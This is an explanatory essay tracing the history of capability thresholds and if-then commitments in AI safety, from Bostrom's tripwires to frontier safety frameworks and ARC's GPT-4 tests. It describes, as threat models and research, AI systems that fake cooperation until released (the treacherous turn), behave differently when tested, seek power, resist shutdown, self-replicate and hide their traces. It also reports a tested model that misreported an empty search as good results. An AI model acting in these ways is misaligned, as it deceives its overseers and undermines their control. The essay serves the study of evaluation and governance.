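# Where capability thresholds and if-then commitments in AI safety came from

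## What is an if-then commitment, and what counts as its origin?

In AI safety, an if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, stated safeguards must be in place before its developer trains it further or releases it. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. Most of these commitments are in policies that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The general name for these policies is now "frontier safety framework". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with such policies when it compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires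 large developers to publish one.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is that people can agree on the rule while disagreeing about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, made this argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such models are decades off, or will never come, can expect the rule to require little more than some tests.

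### From threat model to missing safeguard

The standard example of an if-then commitment concerns a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a specific harm and what capabilities it would need. A trained person on a modest budget may be able to make some biological weapons (experts dispute this), but few people have the training, and very few of those want to kill at scale. A willing expert could perhaps coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could do the same would make this coaching available to anyone able to get past its safeguards. Any step in this account could be false, and some have nothing to do with AI. As Karnofsky points out, strict enough controls on DNA synthesis might stop the attacker however good the advice was.

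The threat model determines which ability the developer looks for, and that ability is much narrower than knowing a lot of biology. Karnofsky describes it as the ability to advise a malicious person, interactively, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and he suggests that "substantial" might mean better than one in ten. He leaves "catastrophic" open but uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a point of reference. Karnofsky calls an ability that triggers a planned response a tripwire. In early writing on AI risk, the word meant a check that stops a system when it detects a dangerous ability or behaviour.

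The next part is the test, or dangerous capability evaluation. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert act as a future model over chat, see where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a quiz on chemistry and biology.

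A model that does badly on a quiz would probably make a poor coach, but doing well doesn't show that it would make a good one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) likewise says that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers worked hard to get the model's best performance. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations.

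The threshold is the level of capability at which the developer has decided in advance that ordinary precautions will no longer be enough. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help, measured against the tools available in 2021, that enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to "significantly help" people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. "Meaningful" and "significantly" are imprecise, so two honest evaluators could read the same results differently. Companies handle some of this uncertainty by acting early. OpenAI has treated a model as over the threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could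 not exclude meaningful help to novices.

Those safeguards have two jobs. The first is to stop users from getting the dangerous advice, for instance by training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. The second is to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could undo the refusal training. A developer can test the first kind of safeguard by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system do harmful things. On Karnofsky's account, the safeguards pass only if the red team can't get the system to do them.

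If the red team succeeds and the developer has no better protections ready, Karnofsky's rule is that the developer should not deploy the model, or even store it, until those protections exist. In practice, that probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* splits this duty between two capability levels. At "High", OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, though for cyberattacks and not biology. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet them.

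### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

The threshold in this example is based on what a model can do. A developer or regulator could instead measure what went into the model, or the harm it is likely to cause. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a different use for each measure.

A compute threshold is a cut-off based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU uses one, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, to help decide which general-purpose models belong in its systemic-risk tier, which carries extra duties. Computation is easy to count, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is only loosely related to a model's abilities and even more loosely to its danger. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. To decide whether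 a release may go ahead, they instead favour capability thresholds, which are more closely related to harm and which existing tests can at least approximate.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone has judged acceptable. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For members of the public, the UK nuclear regulator treats an individual's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

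In principle a risk threshold is the better foundation, because a capability threshold can be worked out from it. Some invented numbers show how. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts at an attack each year by people with access to the model, and let Δ*p* be the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is then

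*n* × Δ*p*.

If society will tolerate at most 0.001 extra attacks a year, and *n* is 0.2 (one serious attempt every five years), then the capability threshold is a Δ*p* of 0.005, or half a percentage point. If safeguards keep nine attempts in ten from getting any help, *n* falls to 0.02 and the developer can tolerate a model ten times as helpful to attackers.

The weak point is *n*, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size moves the threshold by the same factor. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less often how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. They acknowledge a drawback of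 their own proposal, which is that a hard limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

Current usage is looser than this scheme. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as any limit, in numbers or in words, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers action. They say capabilities and compute are among the things that can determine it. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues would class as capability thresholds. According to the 2026 report, company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk of the kind used in aviation. So the use of "risk threshold" in two documents is, by itself, poor evidence that one took the idea from the other.

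### Five components

"If-then commitment" also covers too much to have a single origin. The glossary of the 2026 report would admit almost any agreement or regulation that attaches actions to predefined conditions, and a fire code would pass. The practice in the worked example has five separable parts:

1. Testing before release: the developer examines the model, for faults of any kind, before the public can use it.
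2. Testing for catastrophic harms: the examination covers abilities that could contribute to mass death or comparable damage.
3. A threshold fixed in advance: the developer writes down, before seeing the results, which result would change what it does next.
4. A safeguard promised in advance: the developer ties that result to particular protections.
5. A duty to hold back if the safeguard is missing: without the protections, development or release stops.

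Companies have adopted some of these without the others. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set thresholds but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case, as Karnofsky noted at the time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies. All include safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The two groups of nine are not identical, since Naver's policy has conditions for halting deployment but, on METR's reading, no capability thresholds. Cohere's policy has safeguards but neither thresholds nor halting conditions.

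A company has to set the threshold before testing a model because, once the model is finished, the company has a strong incentive to find the risks acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this point about risk thresholds, and it applies equally to capability thresholds. Companies can still revise thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, the latest of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

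The duty to hold back is the part of an if-then commitment most easily confused with the freedom to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it to. Any company has that freedom, with or without a policy, so a commitment adds something only where it requires the company to stop. Some commitments also have exceptions. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary ones could release a company if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models.

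### Priority, influence and counterfactual impact

The name "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023), which urged major AI companies to set out such commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The practice is older than the name, since Anthropic's policy had by then been public for about a month. The question of where if-then commitments came from can mean at least three things.

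Priority means having the idea first. Dated documents establish it separately for each component of the idea, though an earlier document can always change the answer. METR claims priority in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* when it states that it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023, and it has an interest in that claim.

Showing that one document influenced another requires evidence that the idea passed between them. This can be a citation, a shared author, copied wording, or an acknowledgement from the recipient. An earlier date is not enough, because people can reach the same idea independently. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, which is better evidence than METR's own word would be. But OpenAI also lists international standards, US government guidance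 and industry practice, and doesn't indicate how much it owes to each.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contribution. Estimating it means asking whether the same thing would have happened anyway and, if so, how much later and in what form. The evidence is indirect, because no document can record events that did not happen. It comes from what other people were already working on, what pressures they faced, and what happened in comparable industries that lacked the contribution.

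An invented case shows how priority, influence and counterfactual impact can differ. A town has a low bridge that floods. In March, an engineer named Ana writes to the council proposing that it paint a line on the pier and close the bridge whenever the river reaches it. Nobody has proposed this rule before, so she is first. The council adopts it in April in her words, which proves her influence. Also in April, the town's insurer, which has never seen her letter, starts drafting the same rule for every bridge it covers, to take effect in June. Ana's counterfactual impact is that the rule takes effect two months earlier, which makes nobody safer if the river stays low that spring.

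But if the insurer would have painted its line half a metre higher, Ana's letter matters on every later day when the river stands between the two marks. And if there had been no insurer, and Ana had only copied the rule from an old manual that the council would never have opened, the town would have the rule entirely because of her, even though she wasn't the first to propose it.

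## What did early writing on AI risk say about tripwires and warning signs?

The idea of stopping an AI project when the system shows a dangerous ability is about a decade older than Anthropic's 2023 policy. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed ways to control an "oracle", a very capable AI that only answers questions. These included tripwires that would switch the system off if it did something forbidden. Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability.

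### Bostrom's tripwires

Some of Bostrom's methods for keeping control of a superintelligent system restrict what it can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world or running it on slow hardware. With tripwires, which belong to this group, the developer runs checks on the system and shuts it down if one finds something alarming. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes the developer testing the system without its knowledge and possibly also setting out bait, or "honey pots", to tempt a badly disposed system into revealing itself.

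The checks can look at behaviour, ability or content, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a confined system that pick up signs of an attempt to get out, such as an unexplained radio signal. With an ability tripwire, the developer tests the system regularly and shuts it down if it shows new abilities, improves suspiciously fast or comes close to a capability threshold. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its final goals.

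The ability tripwire looks a lot like a modern capability threshold, and Danaher's summary uses that phrase. The wording is Danaher's, so it isn't evidence that later authors took their vocabulary from Bostrom. The main difference is that an if-then commitment calls for safeguards, while Bostrom's developer shuts the project down, and no list of protections would allow it to restart. Refusals and filters can keep a model's advice from a would-be bioterrorist, but Bostrom probably chose shutdown because he was worried about a system that acts against its own makers and might defeat any safeguards they set up.

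He thought tripwires would be useful mainly during development and in combination with other methods. An advanced system might get round them in an unanticipated way. The developers might also grow impatient if tripwires kept interrupting their work, and undermine the arrangement. This second problem doesn't require an especially clever AI, because the people who installed a tripwire can always reset it.

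### The treacherous turn

Bostrom also described how a dangerous system could pass its tests, and called this the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he imagines years in which smarter AI keeps turning out to be safer. Self-driving cars crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage as they improve. A research team then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. The system cooperates more reliably as its intelligence increases, so the team lets it out. It then turns on them, because cooperation had served its goals only while it was too weak to get its way by force.

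A test helps to separate safe systems from dangerous ones only if they tend to get different results. Suppose a safe system would pass with probability *a* and a treacherous one with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the system is safe as follows:

odds after the test = odds before the test × *a*/*b*.

If the treacherous system imitates the safe one perfectly, *a* equals *b* and the test doesn't change the odds, even after a hundred repetitions.

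A treacherous turn can also happen without pretence. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and charming, but later it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, and tests of that behaviour could not have revealed a plan the system had not yet thought of.

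Ability tests seem more reliable, because a system can hide an ability on purpose only if it can tell that someone is testing it and has a reason to fail. Results from systems that don't yet meet those conditions should still be informative, which is an argument for setting the tripwire early. But it is hard to know how early, and a system trying to keep running may act before anyone can shut it off.

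Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose a tripwire that the AI would trigger itself. The AI would have one final goal, to shut down, and the means of doing so would be behind a barrier that only a dangerous ability could overcome. For example, a developer worried about hacking could lock the off-button in a safe with a cryptographic code. The AI would work for people in exchange for access to the safe, but if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off. Goldstein and Robinson concede that this does not solve the treacherous turn, because a dangerous system could still imitate a safe one until its release. They use "tripwire" in roughly Bostrom's sense, not Karnofsky's later one.

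### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

Bostrom asked whether developers could trust their tests of a particular system. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the wider world would recognise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Some researchers thought AGI was so distant that work on its safety could wait, and Yudkowsky replied that they were waiting for a signal that would never come.

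Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students were filling out a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students seated with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have acted in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone acted in only three of the eight (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large, and Yudkowsky reported that replications and variations had also found strong effects.

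On Yudkowsky's reading, the students could all see the smoke but lacked common knowledge, which means that each person knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is rather poor evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there really was a fire, and he considered smoke coming from under a door a better sign.

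The experiment alone does not establish this reading. A student might take the others' calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless, in which case the problem is still a lack of convincing evidence. Yudkowsky's better argument is that fire alarms get people out of buildings even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But this may be because people have practised responding to alarms since childhood, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. The commenter suggested that a fairly arbitrary AI milestone might also work if people had trained themselves to respond to it. The reasoning behind fixing a threshold in advance is similar, though it doesn't show whether companies' thresholds have ever had that effect.

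Yudkowsky thought that no advance in AI would serve as an alarm, because people could always argue about what it meant. An impressive result shows that AI has improved, but it may also show that the task was easier than it looked. In his view, people mostly learned about chess when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He took the Go program AlphaGo's success more seriously, but thought nobody could know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

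He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences in 2015, one group gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked a very similar question about automating every occupation, gave 121 years. Some of that gap may come from question order, since the second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs. At another conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One of the feats they named was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result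 then was between 50 and 60%. A few months later it rose sharply, though not to 80%.

These examples support Yudkowsky's case against waiting for experts to agree on a date. They are a much weaker argument against if-then commitments, because a developer can test whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a weapon without knowing how far away AGI is. But the social problem could still arise inside a company. If the staff have not agreed beforehand what counts as a worrying result, they could all look at the same result and wait for someone else to object.

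### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was sceptical of AI risk and much more optimistic about warning signs. Writing in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, he compared them to the canaries that miners once used to detect bad air. His examples included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He argued that when one of these warning signs appeared, there would still be ample time to design off-switches and decide on red lines. Until then, he thought, talk of AI destroying civilisation was a distraction from existing problems, such as AI's effects on employment and its use in criminal sentencing.

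Etzioni's argument depends on having "ample time" after the canary. If there is a reasonable chance that human-level AI will follow soon after it, people need to design at least some of the off-switches before the canary appears. His canaries were also signs of general progress, not specifically of danger. For example, a model could help someone plan a poisoning long before it could drive a car.

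In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone tried to turn Etzioni's suggestion into a method. They choose an event they want warning of and ask experts from several fields what AI would have to master first. The experts then meet and draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because an advance there could bring advances in many other areas at once.

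For the trial run, the event was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine in machine learning, five in computer science and others in fields such as philosophy, psychology and animal cognition. They did not ask for forecasts, which they thought the experts had no training to give. They asked what deep learning, the dominant approach to AI, could not do, and rewrote the answers as a list of more than thirty milestones. Two came out as candidate canaries:

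- Symbol-like representations, meaning the ability to form abstract, separable concepts. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this might underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities.
- Flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and update it. They thought this might help a system to keep learning as its data changed.

The result is weaker than the method, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves without convening experts. They called their findings preliminary and the map one of many possible ones. They also warned that identifying the key obstacles to advanced AI could help people overcome them. Their second paper, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), added a worked example about language models that could undermine democracy, and put more weight on giving the public time to debate a technology before it arrives. A canary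 in this sense differs from a tripwire because its main purpose is to start a discussion. The 2020 paper does recommend preparing government responses to each milestone ahead of time, but leaves open what those responses should be.

### Promises with triggers

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, included a promise with a trigger. OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

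This is a striking promise for an AI developer to make, and it is phrased as an if-then commitment. But the trigger is a forecast about another organisation, and the charter does not specify who would make the forecast or decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough. The promise also would not apply if the leading rival were reckless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, used a financial trigger. AI companies would promise in advance to give away a share of any profits that were enormous relative to the world economy. The reasoning is somewhat similar to that behind if-then commitments, since a company gives up little by signing while such profits still look unlikely. But the clause was meant to spread the gains from AI, and a company could comply in full while releasing a dangerous model.

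OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, had a legally binding trigger. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, shows how the two companies tried to make this workable. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a contract dispute. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement substituted a financial test, under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

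Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Compute thresholds would also apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before such a declaration. The clause now had numerical thresholds and an outside judge, which the charter's promise never had, though neither concerned whether the technology was safe. They were probably added because a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and each side had lawyers.

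Both OpenAI triggers became weaker within two days in April 2026. On 26 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), which omits the 2018 charter's promise to step aside and help a rival but does not expressly withdraw it. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so Anna Desmarais (2026) slightly overstated the change when she reported for Euronews, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he gives no condition that would start one.

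The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They are probably right, but this is an inference from OpenAI's published summary.

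### Which components were already there?

Bostrom's ability tripwire has a rough version of four of the five components of an if-then commitment. The developer tests the system before release, looks for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, has some limit in mind and stops when the system reaches it. A historian could reasonably date the general idea of a dangerous-capability limit to 2014, or even 2012. By 2018, OpenAI had publicly stated in its charter a condition under which it would change course.

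Bostrom's tripwire lacked a test that someone could run. In Danaher's account, it specifies no ability, set of tasks or score that would count as too high. Cremer and Whittlestone recommended building benchmarks for their canaries, but a benchmark for flexible memory would measure progress towards human-level AI and reveal little about whether a given model could help to kill people. The charter relied on a forecast, and the $100 billion test measured earning power.

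None of these triggers came with a safeguard that would make it safe to continue. When the condition is met, Bostrom's developer shuts the system down, OpenAI joins its rival and Microsoft loses its licence. A safeguard was hard to specify when the trigger was as broad as AGI or superintelligence, because neither term identifies a particular route to harm to block. With a narrower threat, such as a novice using a chatbot to try to grow a pathogen, a developer can at least work out which answers the chatbot must not give.

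## How did arguments about catastrophe become testable capabilities?

Some of the researchers who built the first dangerous capability evaluations worried less about novices misusing chatbots than about a capable AI system with the wrong goals trying to gain power over people. Nobody could test this argument directly because it concerned the motives of systems that did not yet exist. Researchers made progress by setting aside a system's motives and asking what it could do if it tried.

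### The argument about power

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can plan and understand how power would help their plans.
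2. People have strong incentives to build these systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

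Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% overall, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Small changes in the premises' probabilities change the total a lot. For example, six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 68% multiply to about 10%.

The argument relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that makes this precise. Turner's group defines the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of goals, and proves that the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards high-power situations. Suppose a system can enter either a room with no other exits or a corridor that leads to three rooms, and what it wants is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms.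 The corridor is the right choice three times out of four. Being switched off is like entering the room with no other exits. But the theorem is about goals drawn at random, so a developer cannot use it to work out which goals training has given a particular model.

Carlsmith's version of the argument gives a tester little to work with, because the conclusive evidence is a trillion dollars of damage, by which time a test is no use. He expects that weaker systems might misbehave first, for instance by lying to people or breaking out of a contained environment, and he calls such incidents warning shots. He doubts that they would be enough, because penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that people detect. The warnings could then stop while the problem remained.

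Ngo and colleagues argue that something like Bostrom's treacherous turn could arise in models trained on human ratings of their behaviour, because behaving well would make training less likely to change a model's goals. They criticise most earlier writing as too abstract and poorly connected to modern machine learning. Yet they too find it very hard to predict how such a system would take power, and they consider deploying one an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify how it would do so. That may be a sensible attitude to risk, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires a specific account of how it could take power.

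*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into smaller claims, such as the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. This helps to organise the evidence but leaves open what result would make a particular model too dangerous to release.

### From motives to abilities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already listed some abilities that an AI would find useful for taking over the world, which he called cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, from a reading group on the book, gives five of them: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. The sixth is economic productivity. Each has a use in a takeover; hacking, for instance, could help an AI steal money and hardware or escape human control. Bostrom's table also breaks the superpowers into skills,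 as *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* explains, so that strategizing includes forecasting and planning.

A tester can check for an ability without knowing the system's goals. But Bostrom had in mind a system far better than people at these tasks, and his list included no way to measure how close a weaker system was to that level.

Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list of superpowers, which he credits in a footnote, but his examples are closer to ordinary computing. He describes how a system might gain power by hacking, making money, renting or stealing computing resources, running copies of itself and paying or persuading people to help. Such a system would not need to outperform people at everything, and its success would depend partly on the defences it met.

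In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues considered what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI that already existed or seemed likely within about five years. In these scenarios a person supplies the motive, so the harm doesn't depend on the AI having goals of its own. One example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a particular victim and writes a message to fool them. This takes skilled labour, which limits how many people an attacker can target. AI that could do the research and writing would let attackers target many more people, and researchers can test whether a model can do either task.

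These lists were more useful because developers often could not predict what each new model would be able to do, as Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022. As developers make a language model larger, its average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, almost never added three-digit numbers correctly. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more cases that year and called the abilities emergent.

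Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then its chance of success is

*p*ⁿ.

If a task has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, its chance of completing the task is 12% when *p* is 0.9 and 82% when *p* is 0.99, so a modest improvement at each step looks like a sudden new ability. This is a good objection to the idea that something mysterious happens inside larger models. It is less reassuring about safety, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, an attempt to copy a model to a new server achieves nothing if the last command fails.

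Ngo and colleagues cite Wei's work as a reason to expect new properties to appear with little warning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) opens its discussion of power-seeking with the same point, that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models. A developer that cannot work out a model's abilities from its size has to test for them.

### Barnes's procedure

Beth Barnes led ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. In early 2023 she gave a talk that set out a procedure for getting from a threat to a test. The slides, Barnes (2023), *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, have three steps:

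1. Develop threat models for the next generation of AI systems.
2. Work out what a system would need in order to carry out each threat.
3. Turn those requirements into concrete evaluations and thresholds.

Starting from a threat, rather than from a test, gives the tester a reason to set the threshold at a particular level. One alternative in the slides is to give a participant $100 and measure how much of it a model can persuade them to hand over. This test is simple to run and produces a number, but Barnes notes that it is unclear what level would be dangerous. If the average participant gave up $40, the tester would not know what should follow.

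Barnes chose the threat of a model that copies itself, gets resources and avoids shutdown. Someone might steal the model's weights, or the model might operate through its developer's own service among millions of legitimate requests. It would then make money, rent servers and start more copies. Barnes chose this threat because the ability to copy itself distinguishes an AI from a human wrongdoer, and because most other threats would need many of the same skills, such as planning, using computers and getting people to help.

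Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of the model earns $60 a day, its server costs $50 a day, and starting another copy costs $100. Each copy can then pay for a new one every ten days, so the number of copies initially grows by about 10% a day. A copy that earns only $49 a day cannot cover its server costs. Even at $60, the population shrinks if people find and shut down more than 10% of the copies each day. The model is therefore a threat only if it has several abilities together, and enough of each to overcome whatever defences exist.

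The third step is to turn these requirements into tasks. The tasks below come from Barnes's slides and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 tests. Their pairing with the requirements is approximate because some tasks cover several.

| What the model would need to do | A task that tests part of it |
|---|---|
| Get money or access | Carry out a phishing attack on a particular person |
| Run more copies | Set up an open-source language model on a new server |
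| Deal with obstacles that need a person | Hire someone online to do a simple job |
| Avoid shutdown | Hide its traces on the current server |
| Maintain its own software | Modify the program that lets it use a computer |

A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to a program, called scaffolding, that runs its commands on a server. The model can also write out its reasoning and give part of a job to a new copy of itself. A model meets Barnes's threshold if anyone can get it to replicate, and the threshold explicitly allows fine-tuning, meaning further training to make the model better at using these tools. When a realistic attempt would involve a crime or a long wait, a human tester makes up a plausible response from the outside world.

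One trial used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model then publicly available. The task was to change the scaffolding to report how much more text the model could handle. The model sensibly gave a copy of itself the job of finding the relevant part of the code. The copy ran a search that returned nothing, then wrote that the matches looked good and that it should summarise them. Barnes listed other failures, including breaking the code without checking it and stopping the current program before starting its replacement. She concluded that the model had grasped the basic idea of the task but was nowhere near completing it.

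According to the slides, this kind of testing is expensive and subjective, since people have to play parts of the environment and decide whether the model has succeeded. Barnes thought the cost was reasonable because $1 million of evaluations would be only 1% of a $100 million training budget. Detailed instructions could reduce the subjectivity, though she did not expect them to remove it.

### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

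ARC used this approach on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 connects the test to the older argument. After claiming that power is useful for most objectives, the report introduces ARC's evaluation and describes replicating and acquiring resources as the "specific form of power-seeking" that ARC assessed. Barnes's slides do not cite Bostrom or Carlsmith, so this passage is better evidence of the connection than the resemblance between Barnes's list and theirs.

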